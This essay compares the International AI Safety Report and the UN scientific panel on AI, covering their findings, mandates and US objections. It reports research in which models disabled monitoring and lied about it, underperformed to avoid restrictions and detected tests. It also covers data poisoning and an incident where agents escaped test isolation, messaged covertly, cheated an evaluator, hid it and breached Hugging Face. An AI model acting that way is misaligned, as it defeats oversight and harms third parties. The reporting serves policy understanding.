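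This is a good answer to the complaint that the report isn't binding, but a weaker one to the underlying worry that governments won't feel ownership of it. A nominee's comments on a draft don't commit a government to anything, and a government with no vote on the text gives up little by leaving. When the United States was absent in 2026, the team published anyway, whereas a body that needed consensus might have spent months trying to keep it involved. But the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, and its government now has even less reason to treat the findings as its own.

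### A third edition

The report's future depends on arrangements meant to be temporary. In early 2025, the UK agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page. Bengio would stay on as Chair for that year. The government added that talks on AI governance at the UN and in the network of national AI safety institutes would inform the choice of a home.

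By early October 2026 there appeared to be no public decision on a third full edition, its host or its funding. Mila reported in July that Bengio had also become a co-chair of the UN Panel. Moving the Safety Report to the UN or another intergovernmental organisation could make it more permanent, but member states might then ask for a say over the text. If it stays where it is, the writers can keep their freedom, but a single government could end the series by withdrawing its staff.

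## What the International AI Safety Report found, 2024 to 2026

The Safety Report's findings appear in three editions and two shorter Key Updates. The UK government published the first update, on capabilities and risks, in October 2025 and the second, on safeguards, that November.

Between May 2024 and February 2026, the International AI Safety Report expressed much more concern about biological weapons and cyber attacks. Its assessment barely changed on total employment or on loss of control, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It also expressed less confidence in tests of what AI systems can do, which especially weakens its more reassuring findings.

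### How the editions classify risks

All three editions sort risks into the same categories. Malicious use covers deliberate harm, such as fraud, while malfunctions cause unintended harm, such as when a chatbot gives false medical advice. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the widespread use of AI and can arise even if every system works properly.

The interim and January 2025 editions each divided these categories into 13 topics. The 2026 edition has eight because the team narrowed its scope to "emerging risks". It dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental effects, market concentration and the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. It added one topic, human autonomy, which includes the effects of AI on people's skills and emotional attachments. In one study cited in that section, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI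 a few months after they began using it.

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report listed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, so a topic's removal does not mean that the evidence for it weakened.

The table follows the six questions that run through the whole series.

| Question | May 2024 | January 2025 | October and November 2025 | February 2026 |
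|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Conversation and short programs | Expert level on some science and programming tests | Gold-medal mathematics; two-hour programming tasks at 50% success | Half-hour programming tasks at 80% success; still uneven |
| Biological and chemical misuse | No strong evidence that current systems pose the risk | Some ability to give instructions and solve problems | Systems could soon help; evidence limited and contested | Expert-level information; companies cannot exclude real help to novices |
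| Cyber attack | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Low- and medium-complexity tasks | Companies report use by criminals and state-linked groups | Strong evidence of such use; no fully autonomous attack reported |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities | Current systems lack the capabilities | Some models detect tests and change their behaviour | Current systems lack the capabilities, but show early signs of them |
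| Work | Large effects possible, size disputed | Large effects possible, adoption rapid | Little change in total jobs or wages | No overall effect on jobs; signs of decline for young workers |
| Safeguards | No method gives strong assurance | Immature, but progress possible | Skilled attackers succeed about half the time in ten tries | Improving, with significant limitations |

### What the systems can do

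In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, the best score rose from under 5% for models released in early 2024 to about 26% in August 2025. The October 2025 Key Update attributed much of the progress to rewarding models during training for reaching correct answers, and to giving them more computing power while answering so that they can work through intermediate steps.

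The International AI Safety Report also used a measure called the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of programming and reasoning tasks, give the same tasks to AI agents, and find the length of task at which the agents succeed half the time. In October 2025 the figure was over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The February 2026 edition gives a lower figure of half an hour because it uses an 80% success rate. At 50% the figure was still just over two hours.

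Both figures are now out of date. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier AI, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Bengio and colleagues had reported that the 80% horizon doubled about every seven months, a rate that would allow AI to complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months.

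The February edition also lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including mathematics that requires novel insight. That item now looks outdated. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

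Throughout the series, the International AI Safety Report warned that high test scores may not carry over to ordinary work. In a simulated software firm, the best agents in the October update completed only 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails. The report also said that the best models solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, but that some had apparently memorised parts of it. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*.

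The International AI Safety Report's outlook on future progress changed little between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 and 2025 editions described possible progress as anything from slow to extremely rapid, and the 2026 edition presents four scenarios from stagnation to acceleration. The 2026 edition also gives a wide range for growth in the computing power used to train the largest models. Its key points give 125-fold growth by 2030 as possible without hitting hard limits, while the chapter gives roughly 3,000-fold if growth continues at five times a year. At that rate, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold takes five.

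### Biological and chemical weapons

The interim International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, found "no strong evidence" that current systems could help people develop weapons such as biological ones, but added that future large-scale threats were hard to rule out. Researchers measure this kind of help, which they call uplift, by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The few studies available did not clearly show that AI made pathogens easier to obtain. Bengio and colleagues later noted that these early studies had small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants, so even in 2024 they were weak grounds for reassurance.

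The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 concluded that recent systems had "some ability" to give instructions and solve problems for people reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. The assessment changed because of new experiments that tested whether an AI system could write plans for producing biological weapons. The system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access. In response, one AI company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The report noted that real attempts to produce a weapon still required substantial resources and expertise. Much of the relevant research was classified.

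The October 2025 Key Update cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the participating experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. People normally acquire the practical knowledge this requires through years of laboratory work, and many experts had expected the lack of it to hold novices back. The study measured the quality of the model's advice but did not test whether a novice could act on it.

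Three companies also changed how they released their models in 2025:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and limits on weapons-related use. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would.
- OpenAI applied its "High capability" safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that they could help a novice make a biological weapon.
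- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model's technical knowledge triggered an early warning under the company's rules.

None of the companies that made these decisions announced that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon. The 2024 report had treated the lack of strong evidence as mildly reassuring, whereas in 2025 the companies treated a similar lack of proof as a reason for caution. This was sensible because the models had become more capable, but the number of cautious releases does not show how large the danger is.

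The February 2026 edition includes the most direct evidence of uplift, from a study that Anthropic published on its own model. In that study, AI without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone with harmless stand-ins for steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues called for larger studies to confirm results of this kind. Few exist, they wrote, because researchers who tested the real steps, or published the results, might break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and nobody knows how well success on those tasks predicts success with a weapon. Some experts think the difficulty of obtaining the materials and carrying out the procedures would still stop most novices.

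The February edition also covers specialised biological models, which may matter as much as chatbots. Researchers used one to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria rather than people. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

New evidence has since come from a trial of novices in a biology laboratory, reported in 2026, and from companies' tests of newer models. Anthropic (2026) judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This judgement is stronger than anything in the Safety Report, but it concerns capable organisations, whereas the 2025 decisions were mostly about novices.

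### Cyber attacks

The interim edition reported no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By January 2025, AI systems had found and exploited some software flaws on their own and had helped people find a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The January 2025 edition therefore concluded that AI could do low- and medium-complexity cybersecurity work. The February 2026 edition found "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI. One developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions.

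The best-known test result comes from a competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. The October update correctly calls these flaws "synthetic", but the summary of the 2026 edition refers to 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which sounds more impressive. The cyber chapter's key points add that the result placed the system in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the DARPA final, where the competitors used AI systems, and may come from another contest.

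Elsewhere, results were uneven. One system came in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

Attacks increased in several categories. The main gap in the evidence is whether AI caused the increase. Better detection could explain part of it, and incident reports rarely show whether AI made the difference. The International AI Safety Report therefore left open whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe, and whether it would help attackers more than defenders.

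The International AI Safety Report also stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack without human help. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The incident also exposes a weakness in the Safety Report's classification, which puts cyber attacks under malicious use, although this one seems to have been a malfunction.

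### Loss of control

Since 2024, the central judgement has been that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, and that experts disagree widely about whether future systems will have them. The definition of loss of control has become somewhat stricter, though. The May 2024 report described scenarios in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, while the 2026 edition covers cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The stricter definition makes it easier to conclude that current systems lack the necessary capabilities.

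Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for humans losing control of an AI system. The system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computers or permission to move money. The evidence has grown mainly on the first condition. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

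During one evaluation, o3's written reasoning included the possibility that its task was testing whether it would deliberately perform badly. Models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes the report's central judgement less secure than it looks, because that judgement is based partly on tests of what current systems cannot do.

However, most of these results come from laboratories where researchers deliberately created a conflict, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. When the UK AI Security Institute tested two models on the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, the models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the other steps. The writers could not say whether the behaviour in these experiments would become dangerous as models improve, or when a developer should stop.

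Agents have since gone beyond their intended limits outside a laboratory, in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI moved to contain them, so the incident falls well short of the 2026 definition, but it is better evidence than a staged experiment that agents can evade restrictions in practice.

### Work

The interim edition's discussion of employment was mostly about the future. It said that AI could automate a very wide range of tasks and many people could lose their jobs, but that many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. The January 2025 edition kept this judgement and added that individuals were adopting AI unusually fast.

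By February 2026, more evidence was available on how AI affects employment. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other American research found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen for younger workers since late 2022, but had held steady or grown for older workers. British firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. On one online platform, the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release.

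The productivity studies found conflicting effects. In experiments at large companies, programmers with AI assistance completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. In a smaller trial, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer with AI. They believed it was making them faster, which is a reason not to rely on workers' own impressions. The experiments at large companies are better evidence about typical programmers.

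Most of the employment studies measure exposure, meaning whether AI could perform or assist with the tasks in a job. They seldom have data on whether the employer uses AI, so they can't easily separate its effect from other reasons for hiring fewer young people. Newer data support both parts of the February finding. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

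### Safeguards and company risk management

The 2024 interim report stated that no known method gave strong assurance against harm, and that attackers could typically get round safeguards with "low to moderate effort". The November 2025 Key Update reported that attack success rates published by AI developers fell for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. Another study found that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a model of any size by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data.

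Developers respond by layering safeguards, so that an output filter may catch harmful responses that training did not prevent. This makes attacks harder, but it offers less protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have reversed the process with fewer than 100 training examples. By November 2025 open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so safeguards on a closed model may keep a dangerous capability out of reach for only about that long.

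By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, describes the tests for them, and sets thresholds at which the company would add protections, restrict access or delay a release. Most of these commitments are voluntary. One study found that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

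The November update could not establish whether the frameworks reduce harm, because researchers lack shared measures of how well safeguards work and models change too quickly for realistic trials. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls worked in practice. Companies can also rewrite the frameworks. In February 2026, the month the second full edition came out, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

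## The case for a universal body: the UN scientific panel on AI

For the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, 29 countries nominated advisers. The other 164 UN members had no nominee, although people almost everywhere use the same AI systems. Supporters of a universal body argue that only experts appointed by the whole UN membership can speak to all governments. A minister in Dakar or La Paz has little reason to rely on a report whose chair the British government picked.

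Trust matters more because few governments can check the evidence themselves. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a count of 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies developed 91% of them. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Governments that lack this expertise can rely on the developer or another country's testing institute, or go without an assessment. An assessment by a body they helped appoint gives them another option.

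A broad membership may also change what the experts look for, which is probably the better argument for it. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Safeguards designed for American users may miss a scam conducted in a local language through East African mobile-money services. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Researchers from London, Montreal and California could find such cases, but a panel with Ethiopian, Ugandan and Nigerian members is more likely to look for them.

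However, the UN Panel can only report on existing research. As it acknowledges, most research on AI's effects concerns rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and appointing members from other countries does not produce the missing studies.

Another argument for the UN Panel is permanence, since it is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. Its members hope its scientific character will help its findings survive changes of government. The Safety Report depends on one country's staff and has no comparable protection. Some of the UN's other claims go too far. In the Panel's press release of 1 July 2026, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the realities in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The Panel reviews other people's research and has verified little itself, and governments are free to ignore its report.

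### What resolution 79/325 provides

Governments promised an independent scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit in 2024, according to the UN's background page on the Panel. Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 set the Panel's terms and created the Global Dialogue, the meeting of governments that receives the Panel's reports.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The first term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. According to Minkara, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The resolution asks for regional and gender balance, excludes UN staff, and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Bengio,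 who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The nationality limit may deprive the Panel of some expertise, since most of the people who have built frontier models work in the United States or China. But the limit is based on citizenship rather than place of work, so a scientist at an American university can take a seat as a national of another country.

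The Panel's main task is to publish one summary report a year assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution requires this report to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, and the Panel presents it at the Global Dialogue. Between reports, members may issue briefs on single subjects. The Panel also updates the General Assembly up to twice a year in an "interactive dialogue". A United Nations transcript records the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, opening one such session with Bengio and Ressa.

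None of these clauses lets governments negotiate the text. The UN Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says that the UN does not review or approve the findings and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Governments do have some influence over which subjects the Panel studies, because it has said it is ready to take on tasks that member states set.

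The resolution also limits the Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military uses of AI. The *Preliminary Report* therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Military and non-military uses are hard to separate in practice, because a bank, a criminal or an army can use the same model to find flaws in software. Many governments would probably have refused to let a UN body examine their armed forces' use of AI, so the Panel may not have been possible without the exclusion.

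More than 2,600 people from 140 countries were candidates for the Panel, according to *UN Science Panel* (2026), a news item from the training company Enterprise DNA. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a single list of 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted no, arguing that the Panel exceeded the UN's proper role.

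The vote weakens the claim that all states appointed the Panel. Of the UN's 193 members, only 117 (about 61%) voted for the Panel's members, while 74 abstained or did not vote. Small delegations miss many votes, so their absence need not signal opposition. But the country with about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters voted against. The Panel still has much wider backing than the Safety Report, since four times as many countries voted for its members as nominated advisers to the report's 2026 edition.

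### What the Preliminary Report found

The members first met in March 2026. They held one three-day plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, and published the *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The main text ends on page 46 and cites more than 380 works. The report represents a "broad consensus", meaning no member has to endorse every point.

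The Panel divided its findings into seven domains:

| Domain | Main conclusion | One of the figures behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Capabilities are growing faster than researchers can measure them | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Specialised tools bring real gains where staff and services can support them | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes |
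| Economy | The potential is large, but who will benefit is unclear | Some forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are under 1% over ten years |
| Security, systems and environment | Agents give attackers new tools and new targets | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Regulators should look at how systems persuade people, as well as at what they produce | Additional training made a model up to 51% more persuasive |
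| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few of the world's languages and magnifies risks to children | A British charity assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025 |
| Management and governance | Rules exist but few people measure whether they work | There are over 40 types of governance instrument |

The chapters on applications and culture add the most to what the Safety Report had already covered. One example is a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints and led them through the steps did 127% better. On a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm. A government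 that bought ordinary chatbots for its schools might therefore see practice scores rise while pupils learned less.

Eye-screening software in India also depended on local conditions. It helped prevent blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. Elsewhere in health care, the Panel found that AI brought measurable benefits if clinics could follow up with patients and translation into local languages was reliable.

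The benefit of the Panel's breadth is clearest in its work on languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and over 1,000 of them already have enough digital text and other foundations for developers to include them properly, but current models work well in only a handful. This gap affects safety as well as convenience, as the Tigrinya example shows.

The cyber findings are more recent than those in the February edition of the Safety Report. After Mozilla began using advanced models to check its Firefox browser, security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. A model also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Researchers rated between 15% and 40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion as probable misinformation, and the false claims persuaded people as well as the true ones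 did.

The Panel's conclusion about employment goes further than the evidence supports. It compared the roughly 15% decline it reported among young Americans in exposed jobs with the flat Danish figures, and took the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers one age group in the most exposed occupations, and a national average can stay flat while employment falls among young workers.

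The Panel is franker about the limits of the evidence in its closing list of gaps, where it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- how AI will change the labour market, especially for people starting their careers
- how much AI raises the danger of chemical or biological attacks by non-state groups
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals over its full life cycle
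- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether governance instruments work
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on society

This list is among the most useful parts of the report because it shows governments and funders where research money would help. Companies could fill some of the gap in environmental data by publishing figures they already have. Other gaps, such as the effect of chatbots on public debate, need studies that follow people for years.

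### Whether the Panel had time for depth

A natural objection is that 40 people who had only just met could not assess seven domains in little more than three months, and that the result is broad but shallow. A good deal in the text supports this objection. Biological weapons get a full section in the Safety Report, but the Panel mentions them only in one item on its list of gaps and a few times in passing. One domain has the environment in its title, but the Panel gives no figure for AI's energy or water use.

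There are also signs of haste. According to the executive summary, automated laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. According to the chapters, they produce ten times as much data, which is a much weaker claim because a laboratory can generate more data without discovering more materials. In the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The figure in the economics chapter is roughly 60% of employment in the United States, compared with 1940.

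A third case matters more for policy. The economics chapter reports a median forecast that AI will contribute about 1.2% a year to American productivity growth by 2030, but its footnote describes the same 1.2% as total factor productivity growth, without giving AI's share. That measure covers every source of improved efficiency, so a finance ministry that took the chapter's wording literally could greatly overestimate what AI is expected to add.

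On safety, the Panel often relied on the 2026 Safety Report, citing it for the evidence dilemma, for concerns about AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals, and for the weakness of current governance instruments. This was sensible given the deadline, but on these subjects the Panel's report offers only a partial summary of the Safety Report, so a government that reads both does not get a second assessment.

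The Panel can fairly reply that it labelled the report preliminary. In its July press release, it called the report "initial work" ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. A ministry without AI specialists may also find 46 readable pages on topics from crop forecasts to cyber attacks more useful than a long volume on frontier risks.

More time would have caught the slips but not solved the larger problem, which is the breadth of the mandate. The IPCC devotes a volume to the physical science of climate change alone. A summary report on all the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI will treat most of them briefly. To offer depth, the Panel will probably have to publish thematic briefs.

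### The brief on AI agents and loss of control

The Panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It covers the break-in at Hugging Face that July and the events leading up to it. According to the brief's web page, between May and July agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

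Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and were taking a test called ExploitGym. News reports say they used stolen or compromised credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that OpenAI had never intended for communication. The Hindustan Times says the agents were searching for the answers to the test, but METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

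Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. A goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what the people using the system intend. The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, a goal OpenAI had not given them. They had the skill to break into computers, and the faulty isolation of the test gave them a way out. The 2026 Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, lists essentially the same three conditions but had to illustrate them mostly with staged experiments.

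The Panel's definition of loss of control requires only that people have no reliable way to steer, limit or halt an autonomous system. This is easier to meet than the Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Read literally, the Panel's definition arguably applied to the incident for a time, because agents that repeatedly escape their restrictions are not reliably constrained. The incident did not come close to meeting the Safety Report's definition. Readers of both bodies' publications could easily miss this difference.

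The brief's most important inference is that making a system more competent can worsen this kind of failure. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage. An ordinary system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and developers can often fix this by making it more competent. But when a capable system consistently pursues the wrong goal, greater competence makes it better at reaching that goal, and may also help it find more loopholes and hide its actions more effectively. If this is right, developers cannot assume that the next, more capable model will behave better.

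The brief explains how training can produce behaviour such as cheating an evaluator. Developers reward a model for scoring well on tasks. The model may learn to get a high score without doing the task as intended (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic security. The Panel treats this as the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. The brief identifies failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the company's response, and concludes that developers need several layers of safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, since the agents needed both an unwanted goal and a way out, but they call for different remedies. Better isolation might have stopped this incident, but a fault in how developers train agents would remain after OpenAI had fixed its network.

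The incident alone is weak evidence for the second explanation. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had already set them to look for ways into computer systems, so it is less surprising that they went after an unwanted target than it would be if they had been booking flights. The Panel therefore also relied on wider research and on other observations of misaligned goals. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Its more modest conclusion, that stopping these agents is no assurance that humans will keep control of more capable ones, is hard to dispute.

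The press release uses stronger language. Its summary of the findings ends with the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which all three news reports repeated. Some of the coverage also presented the brief as advice. Legit.ng's headline describes the Panel as calling for stronger safety measures, but the brief makes no recommendations. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments to consider.

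The strongest argument for having a UN body write such a brief is that AI failures can cross borders. An American company's test reached another company's systems, and the next one could reach a foreign hospital or power grid. The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. A body that every government could report to might see more incidents, but the Panel has no such reporting system. For this brief it used the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation, all publicly available.

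Still, the Panel published less than four weeks after METR did, which is very quick for an international organisation. This was partly because it released an "advance unedited version", which it plans to update on the same web page. Agents were not on the list of planned briefs in the *Preliminary Report*, which named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but the Panel had said it would also respond to pressing issues as they arose. However, its first report was thin on the planned subjects, and at the end of September the brief on agents was still the only one on its website.

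The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI intends its next annual report to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That gives the panel about ten months after the *Preliminary Report* to produce it. The Safety Report team took slightly longer to produce its second full edition, which covered a much narrower range of subjects.

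## The case against a central assessment, and the independent alternatives

The United States government opposes international assessment of AI mainly because it expects assessment to lead to international control. Some scholars object to a single official report because they think it makes a young field look more united than it is, and they want more assessments. Researchers have also published several consensus documents without a request from the UN or a summit.

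### The American objections

On 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the UN Panel, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. Its delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the UN press summary *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. AP (2026), which names her as Lauren Lovelace, reports that the United States also refused to give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and thought the selection of members had not been transparent.

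The worry about authoritarian influence has some basis. Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, who its delegate said has close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. But no country can have more than two of the 40 members, and America's European allies still voted for the list. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but this does not explain why he chose these 40.

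The charge of overreach applies less to the Panel, because it is not allowed to recommend policy. Still, it reports to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss what the rules should be. A climate treaty soon followed the IPCC's first report, so an administration that dislikes climate treaties could reasonably expect an AI panel to lead to a similar agreement.

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) contains the fullest version of the argument. Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that policy built around "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He complained that the Global Dialogue and similar forums keep up an atmosphere of fear. He compared AI with nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance if countries had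 not abandoned it for decades. He said that each country should govern AI according to its own people's needs, and that the United States would help by exporting its technology.

This argument is about what officials do with a list of risks, so it would apply even if every item were correct. Kratsios did not dispute any particular finding. But a government cannot tell speculative risks from demonstrated ones unless somebody assesses the evidence. Kratsios would presumably leave that assessment to each country, though few can do it.

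The administration has said much less about the Safety Report. Press reports in February 2026 said it had declined to back the new edition, and Bengio told reporters that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. No government formally signs the report, but Bengio and colleagues list the countries that nominated advisers, and in practice the United States withheld its name from that list.

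The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the previous nominee, gave no public explanation. The United States had left the World Health Organization the month before, so a general withdrawal from international bodies is at least as likely a reason as disagreement with the text. American researchers still helped write the 2026 edition, and American companies reviewed it.

American officials still take part in some international discussions of AI. The United States signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, which Brookings found noteworthy because the country had refused to join the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in July. The month before, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had said that the administration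 was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that he also saw potential benefits in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms" such as cyber attacks and deepfakes. Agreeing on which harms are real is close to what a scientific assessment does, but Helberg said that the administration had not yet decided how to work with other countries on this.

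President Trump took a harder position than Kratsios, who had argued that talk of risk leads to bad policy. Trump spoke at the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the UN Panel published its brief on loss of control. RedState's *Trump* (2026), an article on a conservative site, quotes Trump as saying that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed "super intelligence". He promised to encourage the technology and said that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. According to iDNES.cz's *Trump při projevu v OSN řekl, že po amerických volbách Írán chtít*, a Czech news report, he called warnings about AI a hoax and compared them with warnings about global warming.

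This position is less risky for the United States than for other countries. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, as Tanner and colleagues describe. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before a launch. An American official may therefore be able to ask the people who tested a new model what it can do, while an official in Nairobi has to rely on published information.

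### The argument for several competing assessments

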